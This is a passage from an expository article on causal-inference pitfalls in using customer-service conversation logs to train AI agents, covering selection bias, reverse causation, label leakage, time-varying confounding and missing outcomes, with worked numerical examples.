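Many call centers also sort customers on purpose. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (Ata and Kaşıkaralar, 2026) describes a system in which callers use an automated menu to indicate why they are calling, and software places them in a queue served only by agents with the right skills. The sorting can be fine-grained. *Demonstration of effective UCB-based routing in skill-based queues on real-world data* (2025) uses records from 2001 to 2003 from a US bank where about 1,200 agents took some 50,000 calls on an average weekday. The bank divided its agents into 47 groups by skill and its callers into as many as 17 types. If agents in one group pick up expressions from each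 other, the success rate measured for those expressions will reflect that of the group's callers.

Ata and Kaşıkaralar propose a routing policy that accounts for how likely each group of agents is to resolve each type of call. Such routing makes sense for callers but reduces overlap in the logs, because few calls go to agents other than those who handle them best.

Agents also transfer calls after receiving them. Ata and Kaşıkaralar cite transfer rates from 3.8% to 36.9% among agents who took the same type of call at a US bank. An agent who transfers difficult cases improves their own record. For example, an agent who receives 500 easy faults and 500 hard ones might be able to resolve 90% of the easy faults and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If this agent escalates 300 of the hard faults and the company counts only the chats an agent finishes, 510 of the remaining 700 (73%) are resolved.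 The colleague who receives the 300 escalated faults resolves perhaps a third of them and looks incompetent as a result.

Agents who can choose their customers may be able to avoid difficult ones without escalating anything. *Task Selection and Workload* draws on six years of data from a hospital emergency department, where physicians tended to pick easier patients as their workload grew. This appeared to raise the number of patients treated per shift, but it was associated with lower output after adjusting for patient complexity. A laboratory experiment reproduced the preference for easier tasks and traced it to fatigue and the sense of progress from finishing something. The habit can therefore arise without bonuses, though bonuses probably make it worse. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, warns that rewarding agents for high satisfaction scores can lead them to take quick tickets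 and avoid customers who are already upset.

### What a top-performer flag selects

A company that wants its model to imitate good agents usually has to identify them first. If it ranks its staff by resolution rate, it marks Tom as a good agent and uses everything he wrote as training data.

The model will then greet people with "Happy to help!", which is harmless, but Tom's other habits may be worse. For example, he may suggest a fix before asking whether the customer has a backup, because most of his customers need only tick a box. Four-fifths of his chats concern easy faults, so the model's training data includes few hard ones, and in those the model copies an agent who resolves 30% when a colleague resolves 40%. Unlike random labeling errors, a mistaken flag affects a thousand chats in the same direction.

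Luck adds to the problem. If every agent resolved 60% of the same mix of chats in the long run, and the company ranked them on 80 chats each, the top tenth it flagged would still average about 70% by luck alone.

Agent assignment confounds outcomes less at some firms than at others. The software firm whose support assistant Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied assigned chats by availability, which gives agents less chance of an easy caseload than routing by skill or letting them choose their chats. Researchers have also drawn conclusions from the most and least successful agents. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study of counseling conversations, by Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, considered only the 40 counselors with the best outcomes and the 40 with the worst. The differences between these groups may come from how the counselors behaved or from which texters they had.

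### Effect and selection bias

Suppose some counselors habitually write more cheerfully than others, and their conversations go better. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether the platform should then give those counselors more conversations.

Take two agents, $J$ and $K$. Write $A = J$ for the conversations that went to $J$, and $Y(J)$ for the outcome a conversation would have if $J$ handled it. In this notation, Zhang and colleagues split the observed difference between the two agents as follows:

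$$\mathbb{E}[Y(J)\mid A=J] - \mathbb{E}[Y(K)\mid A=K] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(J)-Y(K)\mid A=J]}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y(K)\mid A=J]-\mathbb{E}[Y(K)\mid A=K]}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

The effect compares the two agents on the conversations $J$ received. The selection bias is how much better $K$ would have done with $J$'s conversations than with $K$'s own.

For Tom and Ines, the left side is 78% − 51%, or 27 points. Ines would have resolved 760 of Tom's 800 easy faults and 80 of his 200 hard ones, or 84% overall. The effect of having Tom instead of Ines is therefore 78% − 84% = −6 points, and the selection bias is 84% − 51% = 33 points. The 84% is not in any log, because Ines never took Tom's chats.

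Random assignment would make the selection bias zero on average, and Crisis Text Line's assignment is fairly close to random. Counselors choose their shifts, but within a shift the platform assigns texters to them at random. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared counselors only within shifts, defining a shift as the same six hours of the same weekday over three months, such as Wednesdays from midnight to 6 a.m. between January and March 2017. For each pair of counselors, they averaged the differences in outcomes across the shifts the two had in common, weighting each shift by the number of conversations the less active of the two had taken in it.

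The within-shift comparison, unlike matching on recorded traits, does not require a record of the texter's state of mind. An analyst has to know how the platform assigned conversations, which its engineers can explain, but not why some texters are harder to help.

### Measuring habits and outcomes in separate conversations

A second bias remains even if assignment is random. The analyst has to infer a counselor's habits from past conversations, and what the counselor wrote in them depends partly on the texter. A counselor who happened to get several good-humored texters will have written more cheerful messages and received better ratings, without being a more cheerful person than other counselors.

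Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by numbering each counselor's conversations in order, then measuring habits in the even-numbered ones and outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. Good-humored texters in the first set can't improve the ratings in the second. The two sets share a counselor, so a habit in one that predicts outcomes in the other comes from the counselor or from something present in all of that counselor's conversations.

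Splitting the conversations doesn't remove the effect of working hours, because a counselor who always works nights has night-time texters in both halves. The method therefore needs the comparison within shifts too. It also requires the conversations to be independent of each other. Zhang and colleagues considered this reasonable because most people contact the service in an acute crisis and seldom come back, and because the platform doesn't deliberately send those who do return to the same counselor. In a sales team whose agents keep their own accounts, the same customer could appear in both halves.

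An analyst could instead look only at how counselors open a conversation, before the texter has had much influence on them. That reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and it excludes every habit that appears only later.

### Which habits still predicted good outcomes

The study covered the 4,861 counselors who had taken at least 80 conversations. They made up 34% of all counselors but handled 83% of the conversations, about 1.18 million. To treat them alike, Zhang and colleagues used only each counselor's first 80 conversations. One outcome label was the texter's answer when the service asked, after the conversation, whether it had been helpful. Texters answered for 29% of conversations, and 87% of the answers were positive. The other label was whether the conversation came to a proper close, as 72% did.

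The habits they measured included the length of conversations and messages, the speed of replies, how positive the wording was, and how closely each message resembled the texter's previous one. They related habits to outcomes using Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares every pair of counselors. It is 1 if the counselor with more of the habit always has better outcomes, −1 if that counselor always has worse ones, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. They calculated it first with habits and outcomes from the same conversations, then from separate conversations, and finally from separate conversations within shifts.

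The correlation between conversation length and proper closes depends heavily on the method. In the first calculation, counselors with longer conversations had far more proper closes. This was nearly a tautology, because a conversation is cut short when the texter abandons it. Abandoned conversations averaged 20.0 messages and closed ones 28.4. Measuring length and outcome in separate conversations greatly reduced the correlation. Comparing within shifts reduced it further, and it was no longer statistically significant.

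Counselors' messages were significantly more positive in conversations that texters rated as helpful. But Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this link to circumstances and to the texters' own influence on the exchange, and conclude that choosing counselors with a positive style should not be expected to improve either outcome. Lefkowitz (2020), in *Research explores hallmarks of effective conversations*, an account of the study for Cornell University, explains that it may be easier to use positive words with people who are less distraught.

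Two habits looked more useful for improving ratings after both corrections. Counselors who wrote longer messages or echoed the texter's language more closely tended to get better ratings than colleagues on the same shift. All of these habits had correlated with good outcomes in earlier research, and an analyst could not have determined from the raw correlations which to trust.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the habits predicted later performance. They measured each counselor's habits in the first 40 conversations and trained a model on half of the counselors to predict which of two counselors on the same shift would do better in the next 40. When tested on the other half, the model picked the counselor with the better ratings 56.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For proper closes, it was barely better than guessing, at 50.8%.

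A model that used a counselor's previous ratings instead of their habits was right only 53.1% of the time, which should worry anyone who flags top performers based on past results. One likely reason is that 40 conversations yield only about 12 ratings. With so few ratings, 87% of them positive, chance alone moves a counselor's score by around ten points in either direction. For proper closes, which the platform records for every conversation, past results did slightly better than habits, at 51.6%.

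To estimate how much the platform would gain from acting on such predictions, Zhang and colleagues simulated a policy in which the counselors with the highest predicted success took all the conversations in their shift. They estimated the policy's result from how those counselors had done in that shift and compared it with the average for everyone. The ratings simulation used 55 shifts with enough data, and ratings improved significantly at every cutoff tested. When only the top quarter of counselors took conversations, ratings rose in 74% of shifts. Choosing counselors by their past ratings brought no significant improvement, but the difference between the two policies was not significant either.

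In the simulation for proper closes, which used 138 shifts, choosing counselors by their record of past closes helped significantly when the top half or top three-quarters took the conversations, but choosing them by their habits didn't help. A past record can therefore contain information about skill if the company has enough outcomes per agent and compares agents who drew from the same pool of customers.

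The simulation assumes that a counselor who takes several times as many conversations remains as good as before. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers might be unavailable or unwilling, and that the extra load might harm both them and their work. They regard the simulation as a check on whether a real experiment would be worth running.

Assignment within shifts wasn't fully random either. The platform gives priority to texters who are clearly suicidal, and experienced counselors may handle several conversations at once, so what happens in one can affect another. Shifts are also defined coarsely, as six-hour bins over three months, so two counselors in the same bin may never have been online together. One may have worked at midnight in January and the other at five in the morning in March. Some selection bias could remain within the bins, though presumably much less than in a comparison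 across the whole week.

A more basic limit is that the study's results can help decide which counselor should take a conversation, but they don't show what would happen if a supervisor told the other counselors to write longer messages. Zhang and colleagues say that such an instruction might have no effect, since long messages could be a sign of eloquence or another skill that the instruction wouldn't teach.

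For training data, the study's method therefore suits imitation better than preference pairs. A company that has identified a truly better agent can copy all of that agent's replies without knowing which habits matter, but to mark one reply as better than another, it needs to know about the replies themselves. Imitation still copies only the words. If Ines succeeds because she reads error logs carefully, a model trained on her replies without access to the logs will sound like her but won't diagnose problems as she does.

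### Using agents as an instrument for a phrase

If customers are assigned to agents at random, the agent may seem to be a usable instrument for estimating the effect of a phrase. Some agents say "You can cancel at any time" often and others rarely, so a customer's chance of hearing it depends partly on which agent they get, and that has nothing to do with the customer.

Economists have used this idea widely. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) counts at least 136 studies. The standard example is a court that assigns defendants to judges at random. Some judges are much more severe than others. In New Jersey in 1932, the most severe judge in one study imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. By comparing what later happened to each judge's defendants, a researcher can estimate the effect of imprisonment without knowing everything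 the judges considered.

With two agents, the estimate is again the difference in success rates divided by the difference in phrase use. With many agents, it is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y_i,\,p_{J(i)})}{\mathrm{Cov}(T_i,\,p_{J(i)})}$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ contains the phrase, $Y_i$ is the outcome, and $p_{J(i)}$ is the rate at which the agent in that conversation says it.

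Estimating those rates from few conversations can reintroduce the confounding that the instrument should exclude. If each agent has only ten conversations, each one makes up a tenth of its own agent's rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025) show in *Leniency Designs* that the resulting bias is roughly the bias of a plain comparison divided by the expected F statistic, which measures how strongly the choice of agent predicts the phrase. At an F of 5, about a fifth of the original bias remains. They recommend calculating each agent's rate without the conversation in question and comparing agents only with others who could have received the same case. For patent examiners, that means others in the same specialist unit at the same time. These two precautions closely resemble the use of separate conversations and shifts at Crisis Text Line.

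The agent must also affect the outcome only through the phrase, a requirement economists call the exclusion restriction. Neither precaution helps with this. If the company assigned chats to Tom and Ines at random, each would receive as many easy faults as hard ones, and Tom would resolve 60% and Ines 67.5%. Ines says "Let me take a look" in every chat and Tom never does, so the estimated effect of the phrase is the 7.5-point difference in resolution rates divided by 1, the difference in how often they use it. But the phrase has no effect in this example, and the 7.5 points are due to Ines's skill.

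A phrase that the two use at more similar rates produces an even larger error. If Ines writes "Thanks for your patience" in 40% of her chats and Tom in 25% of his, the estimate is 7.5 / 0.15, or 50 points. In general, let $q_j$ stand for what everything else about agent $j$ contributes to success. If the phrase has the same true effect $\beta$ in every conversation, the two-agent estimate equals

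$$\beta + \frac{q_J - q_K}{p_J - p_K}$$

Dividing by the difference in phrase use makes the method work when the agents are otherwise identical, but it magnifies the effect of any other differences between them.

Having many agents could help if their other qualities were unrelated to how often they say the phrase, because the effects of those qualities would then cancel out across agents. Chyn and colleagues call this condition average exclusion and consider it a strong assumption even in court, where a judge who decides on detention may also decide whether the defendant gets a public defender. If the judges who release more people also appoint more defenders, the estimated effect of release includes some of the effect of having a lawyer. For patent examiners, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues find exclusion reasonable unless the examiners also do other things, such as giving firms advice.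 Giving advice is most of a support agent's job, and agents who reassure customers probably also listen better and check their answers more often. The condition is therefore likely to fail for the phrases a company would want to study.

In principle, the company could measure those other habits too and use the agents as instruments for all of them at once. It could estimate as many effects as it has agents, if the agents differ enough from each other and the effects are constant and add up. But it would have to list and measure every habit that matters, including accuracy, timing and any others nobody has thought of yet. Chyn and colleagues add that when effects vary between customers, the method yields sensible averages only under restrictive conditions on how the decision-makers choose among the options. Varying effects cause problems even when the company studies a single phrase. For example,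 one agent may use it to reassure only doubtful callers while another reassures only those about to buy. The estimate can then give some customers negative weight and even have the wrong sign.

Agent assignment is a more credible instrument when it stands for something broad. *The Causal Effect of Service Satisfaction on Customer Loyalty* uses the chance assignment of service employees to waiting customers to estimate how satisfaction affects loyalty. Much of what an employee does well or badly affects loyalty through the customer's satisfaction, so there are fewer other ways for the employee to affect it, though persuading customers to sign a two-year contract would be one. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the counselor, within a shift, as an instrument for the kind of conversation the texter gets, which is far broader than any one phrase.

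A company that divides its customers at random between two versions of an AI agent learns which version to keep. The random division identifies one of the nine causal effects that Fresh and Shin distinguish in conversations, the effect of deploying one conversational system instead of another. If the better version also says "Let me take a look" more often, the company still can't credit the phrase, because retraining will have changed many other replies too.

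## When the outcome, or signs of it, prompts the phrase

Even if every agent gets the same mix of customers, what an agent says depends on how the conversation is going. Agents confirm an order after the customer agrees to buy, and they apologize when the customer sounds angry. This is reverse causation, in which the outcome, or an early sign of it, prompts the phrase.

The outcome may have prompted a phrase even if the log shows the phrase first. A company usually records the sale or the rating after the last message, so every phrase in the transcript seems to come before the outcome, but the customer may have decided ten minutes earlier.

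### Phrases that follow success

Zhang and colleagues give "you're welcome" as an extreme case. Agents say it when customers thank them, and customers mostly thank agents who have helped. Justine Zhang told Lefkowitz that the phrase is "basically a signal that the conversation has already gone pretty well". Telling agents to say it more often would therefore probably not improve outcomes.

Order confirmations are tied even more closely to the outcome. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sales calls end in a sale. Agents say "You'll get a confirmation email" in 190 of the 200 sold calls and, for some other reason, in 8 of the 800 lost ones. If a script pairs every sold call with every lost one, a Bradley–Terry model gives the phrase

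$$w^* = \ln\frac{190 \times 792}{10 \times 8} = \ln 1{,}881 \approx 7.5 \text{ points}$$

Strong customer selection added only 1.39 points to the score of the useless annual-plan phrase. If agents said a confirmation phrase after every sale and at no other time, that phrase would have no finite best score, because raising its score would always lower the loss.

Adjusting for the conversation up to the phrase helps. Once a caller has said "Yes, I'll take it," the call almost always ends in a sale with or without the confirmation, so the phrase is no longer credited with the sale. Adjusting only for what the company knew about the caller beforehand doesn't help, because even among callers who were equally ready to buy, only those who buy hear the confirmation. The log contains hardly any calls in which an agent confirmed an order that the customer hadn't placed, so it provides no evidence about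 what would happen if a trained model started doing so.

### Phrases prompted by trouble

A helpful phrase can look harmful when a bad sign prompts it, as reassurance did when agents gave it mostly to doubtful callers. Suppose a company talks to 1,000 customers whose contracts are about to end, and 200 of them threaten to leave. Without a discount, 30% of those 200 would stay, and so would 75% of the other 800. A discount raises everyone's chance of staying by 20 percentage points. Agents offer it to 160 of the customers who threaten to leave and 40 of the others.

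| | Threatened to leave | Did not threaten | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an offer | 80 of 160 stayed (50%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 118 of 200 (59%) |
| Without one | 12 of 40 stayed (30%) | 570 of 760 (75%) | 582 of 800 (73%) |

Customers who were offered a discount stayed 59% of the time and the others about 73%, so the offer seems to lower retention by 14 points. In preference pairs drawn from these conversations, the offer scores −0.62, and when only one conversation in a pair contains it, that conversation loses about 65% of the time. A model trained on these pairs learns to withhold discounts. Yet offering a discount to every customer instead of none would raise retention from 66% to 86%, although the outcome label doesn't include what the discounts would cost.

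The same error can affect apologies, because agents mostly apologize when something has gone wrong. If the log records the threat or complaint before the agent's reply, comparing customers within each column of the table recovers the correct 20 points. But the log may omit what the agent was reacting to, such as a sigh.

### Labels inferred from the closing turns

Some outcome labels come from a model that reads the transcript, and the agent's phrase can then help to decide the label. Cresta's *When the Call Runs Too Long* describes how one supplier of contact-center software builds such models. Cresta often infers a sale from the last turns alone, because customers usually agree or decline near the end. It reports an average accuracy of 92% for these models and an F1 score of about 0.88. (F1 combines the share of inferred sales that are real with the share of real sales that the model finds.)

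Inferring whether a call was resolved requires both its last turns and the customer's reason for calling, so Cresta extracts the reason from the opening of the call and combines it with the closing turns. A client checked a model of this kind and found it 95% accurate.

The closing turns include the agent's words, so if the agent writes "Glad we got that sorted," the labeling model may count the chat as resolved even if the customer has just given up. This is a form of label leakage, in which the training text contains something that produced the label or resulted from it.

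A small leak can create a sizable false effect. Suppose agents use Tom's phrase in a quarter of chats and resolve 60% of chats whether or not they use it. The labeling model correctly marks 95% of the resolved chats as resolved. It also wrongly marks some unresolved chats as resolved: 5% of them when the phrase is absent and 25% when it is present. The recorded resolution rate is then 67% with the phrase and 59% without it, even though the labels are 93% accurate overall.

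Randomizing the phrase would not remove this gap, because the error lies in how the company measures the outcome and would recur in every trial that used the same labels. The company can instead take the outcome from a source outside the conversation, such as payment records. It can also have people check a sample of labels and calculate separate error rates for chats with and without the phrase, since a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the two rates differ.

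Cresta reports another error that could favor particular phrases. For long calls, it sometimes splits the transcript into chunks and passes a running summary from one to the next. If the summary omits the customer's original request, a later payment or an added drinks package can look like a new booking. Agents who are good at selling extras would then get credit for false bookings.

### A mood that is both a cause and a result

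In the discount example, the company could correct its estimate of the discount's effect by adjusting for the threat to leave. The same adjustment fails for anything the agent said before the threat, because the agent may have provoked or prevented it.

The same difficulty arises with medical treatments that continue over time. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an HIV drug. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, predicts whether the patient will receive the drug and whether they will survive, and earlier doses also change the count. Similarly, a customer's mood in the middle of a conversation influences the agent's next reply and the outcome, and it results partly from the agent's previous replies.

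Suppose 2,000 customers write in to complain. The chat software picks half of them at random, and agents open those chats with an acknowledgment, "That shouldn't have happened." Of these customers, 20% threaten to leave, compared with 60% of the others. Agents then offer a discount to 80% of the customers who threaten to leave and 5% of those who don't. The chance of staying depends on the threat and the discount in the same way as before.

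| Customers who stayed | Threat, offer | Threat, no offer | No threat, offer | No threat, no offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 80 of 160 | 12 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 570 of 760 |
| No acknowledgment | 240 of 480 | 36 of 120 | 19 of 20 | 285 of 380 |

An analyst who ignores the threat will again conclude that discounts drive customers away. Adjusting for the threat gives the correct effect for the discount but makes the acknowledgment appear to have no effect, since each column has the same rate in both rows. The acknowledgment actually raises retention by 18 points, entirely by preventing threats.

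*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives two reasons why ordinary adjustment fails here. The first, shown in the table, is that holding the threat fixed blocks part of the effect of the earlier reply. The second is collider bias, which arises when an analyst compares people within groups whose membership depends on both the treatment and a hidden trait.

Suppose half of the customers have an offer from a rival company, which makes them more likely to threaten to leave and more likely to actually leave. The agents don't know about the offers. After an acknowledgment, 40% of customers with an offer threaten to leave and none of the others do. Without one, the figures are 80% and 40%. Everyone who threatens despite an acknowledgment therefore has a rival offer, compared with two-thirds of those who threaten without one. Among customers who don't threaten, 37.5%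 of those who received an acknowledgment have an offer, compared with 25% of those who didn't. In both groups, the customers who received an acknowledgment are harder to keep, so adjusting for the threat could make a helpful acknowledgment look harmful.

### Adjusting turn by turn

The remedy is to adjust each reply only for what came before it. Call the two replies $A_1$ and $A_2$, what the company knew before the first one $L_1$, and what happened between them $L_2$. The potential outcome $Y(a_1,a_2)$ is the result if the agent gives reply $a_1$ and then $a_2$. The sequential no-confounding assumption has two parts:

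$$A_1 \perp Y(a_1,a_2) \mid L_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_2 \perp Y(a_1,a_2) \mid L_1, A_1, L_2$$

The sign $\perp$ means "is independent of". This condition is Fresh and Shin's sequential ignorability, now required at every reply under study. Consistency and overlap must also hold at each reply.

Under these assumptions, the g-formula gives the average outcome for any sequence of replies. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, write it for two time points as

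$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \sum_{l_1}\sum_{l_2} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid l_1,a_1,l_2,a_2]\;P(l_2 \mid l_1,a_1)\;P(l_1)$$

The g-formula differs from ordinary stratification only in how it weights the groups. Ordinary stratification uses the overall rate of threats, while the g-formula uses the rate after the reply $a_1$. In the example, $L_1$ is empty because the software chose the opening at random. For an acknowledgment followed by a discount, the g-formula gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95% = 86%. Ordinary stratification uses the overall threat rate of 40% and gives 77%, with or without the acknowledgment.

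| Replies | Plain average | Stratified by threat | G-formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment, offer | 59% | 77% | 86% |
| Acknowledgment, no offer | 73% | 57% | 66% |
| No acknowledgment, offer | 52% | 77% | 68% |
| No acknowledgment, no offer | 64% | 57% | 48% |

Only the last column is correct. By the plain averages, the best policy appears to be acknowledging the complaint and never offering a discount, but that is 20 points worse than acknowledging the complaint and offering a discount.

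Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answers by another route. The weight now depends on the probability of all the replies the agent gave in the conversation:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,A_{i1}=a_1,\,A_{i2}=a_2} \frac{Y_i}{\hat P(A_{i1}\mid L_{i1})\;\hat P(A_{i2}\mid L_{i1},A_{i1},L_{i2})}$$

For an acknowledgment followed by a discount, the 80 customers who threatened and stayed count 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 times each. The 38 who stayed without threatening count 1/(0.5 × 0.05) = 40 times each. The weighted total is 200 + 1,520 = 1,720 of 2,000 customers, or 86%.

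The choice of method can change whether a treatment appears to help or harm. Shinozaki and Suzuki constructed a cohort of 15,000 patients in which they knew every potential outcome. Two successive treatments together lowered the risk of a bad outcome by 18 points. In a plain comparison, the treatments appeared to raise the risk by 12 points, and with ordinary standardization they appeared to have almost no effect. The g-formula and the weights both recovered the 18-point reduction.

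Conversations are much longer than two turns, and both methods get harder with every reply. Six yes-or-no choices produce 64 possible sequences, and twenty produce more than a million. The weights also multiply, so a conversation in which the agent makes twenty such choices, each with probability one half, counts about a million times. Analysts therefore often fit a marginal structural model, which describes all the sequences with a few numbers. In this example, expected retention is exactly 48% plus 18 points for the acknowledgment and 20 for the discount.

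Such a model can be wrong, and so can the model that supplies the probabilities. Shinozaki and Suzuki tried a slightly simplified model of how likely each patient was to get the second treatment. That treatment actually lowered the risk from 66% to 62% for patients who had not had the first one. With the simplified model, it appeared to raise their risk from 62.5% to 63.9%, even though the structural model was correct.

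A company that labels one reply at a time can avoid much of this by adjusting for the conversation up to that reply and not for anything after it. The result then depends on what the agents did next. In the 2,000 chats, retention was 70% after an acknowledgment and 58% without one, a difference of 12 points instead of 18. The difference is smaller because agents gave discounts to 500 of the customers they hadn't acknowledged and to only 200 of those they had. If the company trains a model that never offers discounts, an acknowledgment from that model will raise retention by 18 points.

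### Partial remedies

Studying only the early turns reduces the problem but eliminates it only if the agent speaks first. Fresh and Shin note that when the other person opens the conversation, even the agent's first reply responds to what that person said. In most support chats, the customer writes first. The early turns also contain few discounts or apologies.

Deleting everything after the customer's decision removes "you're welcome" and the order confirmation, but a lost call often has no moment of decision. If the company cuts the sold calls at "Yes, I'll take it" and keeps the lost ones whole, "Have a good day" will appear only in lost calls, and the model will learn to avoid it. (Conversation length was misleading at Crisis Text Line for a related reason, because abandoned conversations were short by definition.) A safer rule is to compare conversations at the same turn and leave out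 those in which the customer has already decided. This still leaves phrases prompted by earlier signs, such as "Shall I set that up for you?", which an agent usually asks after noticing that the customer is about to say yes.

Finding where in the conversation the customer decided is also difficult. Cresta warns that when a customer asks for help after buying something, the sale may come before the closing turns that its model takes as input.

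Matching conversations on their state is more promising, because it can handle both good and bad signs. The sales agent in *Selling in the Wild* learned from pairs matched this way. Cresta's *Bridging the Performance Gap* describes a similar change of method. The company first compared top and bottom performers across 340,000 conversations. With 6 million conversations, it looked instead at the moment when an agent can either do something or not.

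In Cresta's *Sales Performance Gap 2.0*, software prompts the agent when an opportunity arises, records whether the agent follows the prompt, and relates this to the outcome. At a large US telecommunications company, 3.3% of conversations ended in a home internet sale when agents followed the prompt to offer it, and 0.5% when they didn't. The software also checked whether the customer's address qualified, which removes one obvious difference between the groups.

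The agents still chose when to follow the prompt, and how the customer sounded could have influenced that choice. Suppose receptive customers buy home internet 5% of the time and others 0.1% of the time, whatever the agent says. The same gap would then appear if 65% of the customers who heard the offer were receptive, compared with 8% of those who didn't hear it. Selection that strong seems unlikely, and customers would rarely buy home internet without hearing about it. The offer therefore probably caused some of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much.

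With another phrase, even the direction of the bias is unclear. At a large US bank, collectors who asked debtors "how close can you come?" got promises to pay 30% more often than those who assumed the debtor could pay in full. Collectors may have asked this of people who had just said they were short of money, which would hide some of the question's benefit. They may also have saved it for people who seemed willing to talk, which would exaggerate the benefit.

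Matching also depends on how finely the company describes the state. Broad categories, such as the low, medium and high civility that Fresh and Shin suggest, make matches easier to find but leave larger differences within each category. In the discount example, suppose 100 of the 200 threats are mild and 100 are serious. Without a discount, 40% of customers who make mild threats stay, compared with 20% of those who make serious ones, and the discount raises each rate by 20 points. Agents offer it to 65 of the customers who make mild threats and 95 of those who make serious ones. If the company matches only on whether a customer made a threat, it finds that 48.1% stay with an offer and 37.5% stay without one. The discount then appears to add 10.6 points, about half its true effect.

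### When in a call warm language helps

Research on service calls shows how much an experiment can add to logs like these. In *When Language Matters*, Packard, Li and Berger (2023) asked when in a call agents should sound warm and when they should focus on the task. They counted emotional words, such as "happy", and words for thinking, such as "diagnose", in every turn of 185 calls to an online retailer and 204 to an airline. Then they estimated how the use of each kind of word at each moment of the call related to the customer's later rating.

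Both companies' customers were more satisfied when agents used warm language at the start and end, and task-focused language in the middle. At the retailer, ratings were lower when agents used task-focused language at the start. Earlier field studies had found warmth less useful. The accepted manuscript of *When Language Matters* cites two from 2018 in which warm language weakened the benefit of problem-solving language.

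The calls provide only correlations, and reverse causation is most likely at the end of a call, when "It was my pleasure" is easy to say to a pleased customer. Packard and colleagues controlled for 22 factors in the retailer's calls, including call length and whether the agent resolved the issue. In a further analysis, they considered the customer's own language, turn by turn. These controls address some confounding, but an agent's opening words may affect call length, issue resolution and the customer's language. Adjusting for these variables may remove part of the effect of a warm opening or add collider bias.

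The researchers consider reverse causation unlikely because the ratings came after the agents had spoken. But they recognize that agents may sense a customer's satisfaction early and adapt to it, and they ran four experiments to test causation directly. In the first, 686 people each read one of five real calls, either with the agent's original words or with warmer words in the first and last quarters. Those who read the warmer version expected to be more satisfied with the agent (5.10 versus 4.61 on a seven-point scale).

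Another experiment, with 603 people, compared all eight ways of making the beginning, middle and end of a call either warm or task-focused. The order warm, task-focused, warm scored higher than the other seven. One of those differed from it only at the beginning and another only at the end, so warmth helped in both places. In the last experiment, the two versions contained the same number of warm and task-focused words in a different order, and the warm, task-focused, warm order again scored higher, 5.74 to 5.06.

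Someone reading a written transcript cannot influence what the agent says, which rules out reverse causation but also excludes any effect that warm words have by changing how the customer behaves for the rest of the call. The participants were imagining themselves as customers and had no problem to solve or contract to renew. Packard and colleagues recommend field experiments as a next step.

In the retailer's calls, customers were also more satisfied when agents asked questions between 15% and 57% of the way through, and less satisfied when agents asked them between 60% and 85%. The researchers ran no experiment on this pattern. Late questions may annoy customers, or agents may be asking them because the first solution didn't work.

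## Conversations with no recorded outcome

A company rarely learns how all its conversations ended. Most customers ignore surveys, most users close a chat without clicking anything, and a sale appears in the conversation log only if someone can match the buyer to the chat. If the company trains only on conversations with a known outcome, a phrase can look helpful even if it has no effect on the outcome and agents use it at random.

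Suppose 70% of customers are satisfied whatever the agent says, and 20% of both satisfied and dissatisfied customers answer the survey. Some agents end their chats with "If I made your day, please leave a rating." This doubles the response rate among satisfied customers to 40% and leaves the rate among dissatisfied customers at 20%.

| | Satisfied customers who rated | Dissatisfied customers who rated | Measured satisfaction |
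|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chats with the phrase | 280 of 700 (40%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 280 of 340 (82%) |
| 1,000 chats without it | 140 of 700 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The phrase appears to raise satisfaction by 12 points. This is collider bias again, because the phrase and the customer's satisfaction both affect whether the customer leaves a rating. Randomizing the phrase would not remove the bias, because customers would still decide afterwards whether to leave one.

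In preference pairs drawn from the rated chats, the phrase scores

$$w^* = w_{\text{all}} + \ln\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_0}$$

where $w_{\text{all}}$ is the score it would get if everyone answered. The symbol $\rho$ stands for the response rate of satisfied customers divided by that of dissatisfied ones, with the phrase ($\rho_1$) and without it ($\rho_0$). Here $w_{\text{all}} = 0$, $\rho_1 = 2$ and $\rho_0 = 1$, so a useless phrase gets $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ points.

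By the same formula, missing ratings bias a phrase's score only if the phrase changes who answers. If dissatisfied customers answered three times as often as satisfied ones in both groups, measured satisfaction would fall from 70% to 44% both with and without the phrase, so the score would stay at zero. An agent can also bias the score by asking for a rating only when the customer sounds pleased.

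### What reweighting can repair

Let $R = 1$ if a conversation has a recorded outcome and 0 if it doesn't. As before, $T$ marks the phrase, $Y$ is the outcome and $X$ is what the company knows about the customer. Statisticians call outcomes missing at random if

$$R \perp Y \mid X, T$$

Outcomes are missing at random if, among customers with the same recorded traits who were told the same thing, those who answer are no more or less satisfied than those who don't. Otherwise, the outcomes are missing not at random.

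Suppose half of the customers are members of a loyalty program, and 80% of members are satisfied, compared with 60% of non-members. Agents tell some customers, "Members earn points for answering our survey." This raises the members' response rate from 20% to 60%, whether they are satisfied or not. In 1,000 chats with this phrase, 300 members and 100 non-members answer, and 240 of those members and 60 of those non-members are satisfied. Measured satisfaction is 75%, compared with 70% in chats without the phrase, so the phrase appears to add five points.

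Inverse-probability weighting corrects this if the weights use each group's probability of answering instead of its probability of hearing the phrase. The weighted total is 240/0.6 + 60/0.2 = 700 satisfied customers in 1,000, which is the correct 70%.

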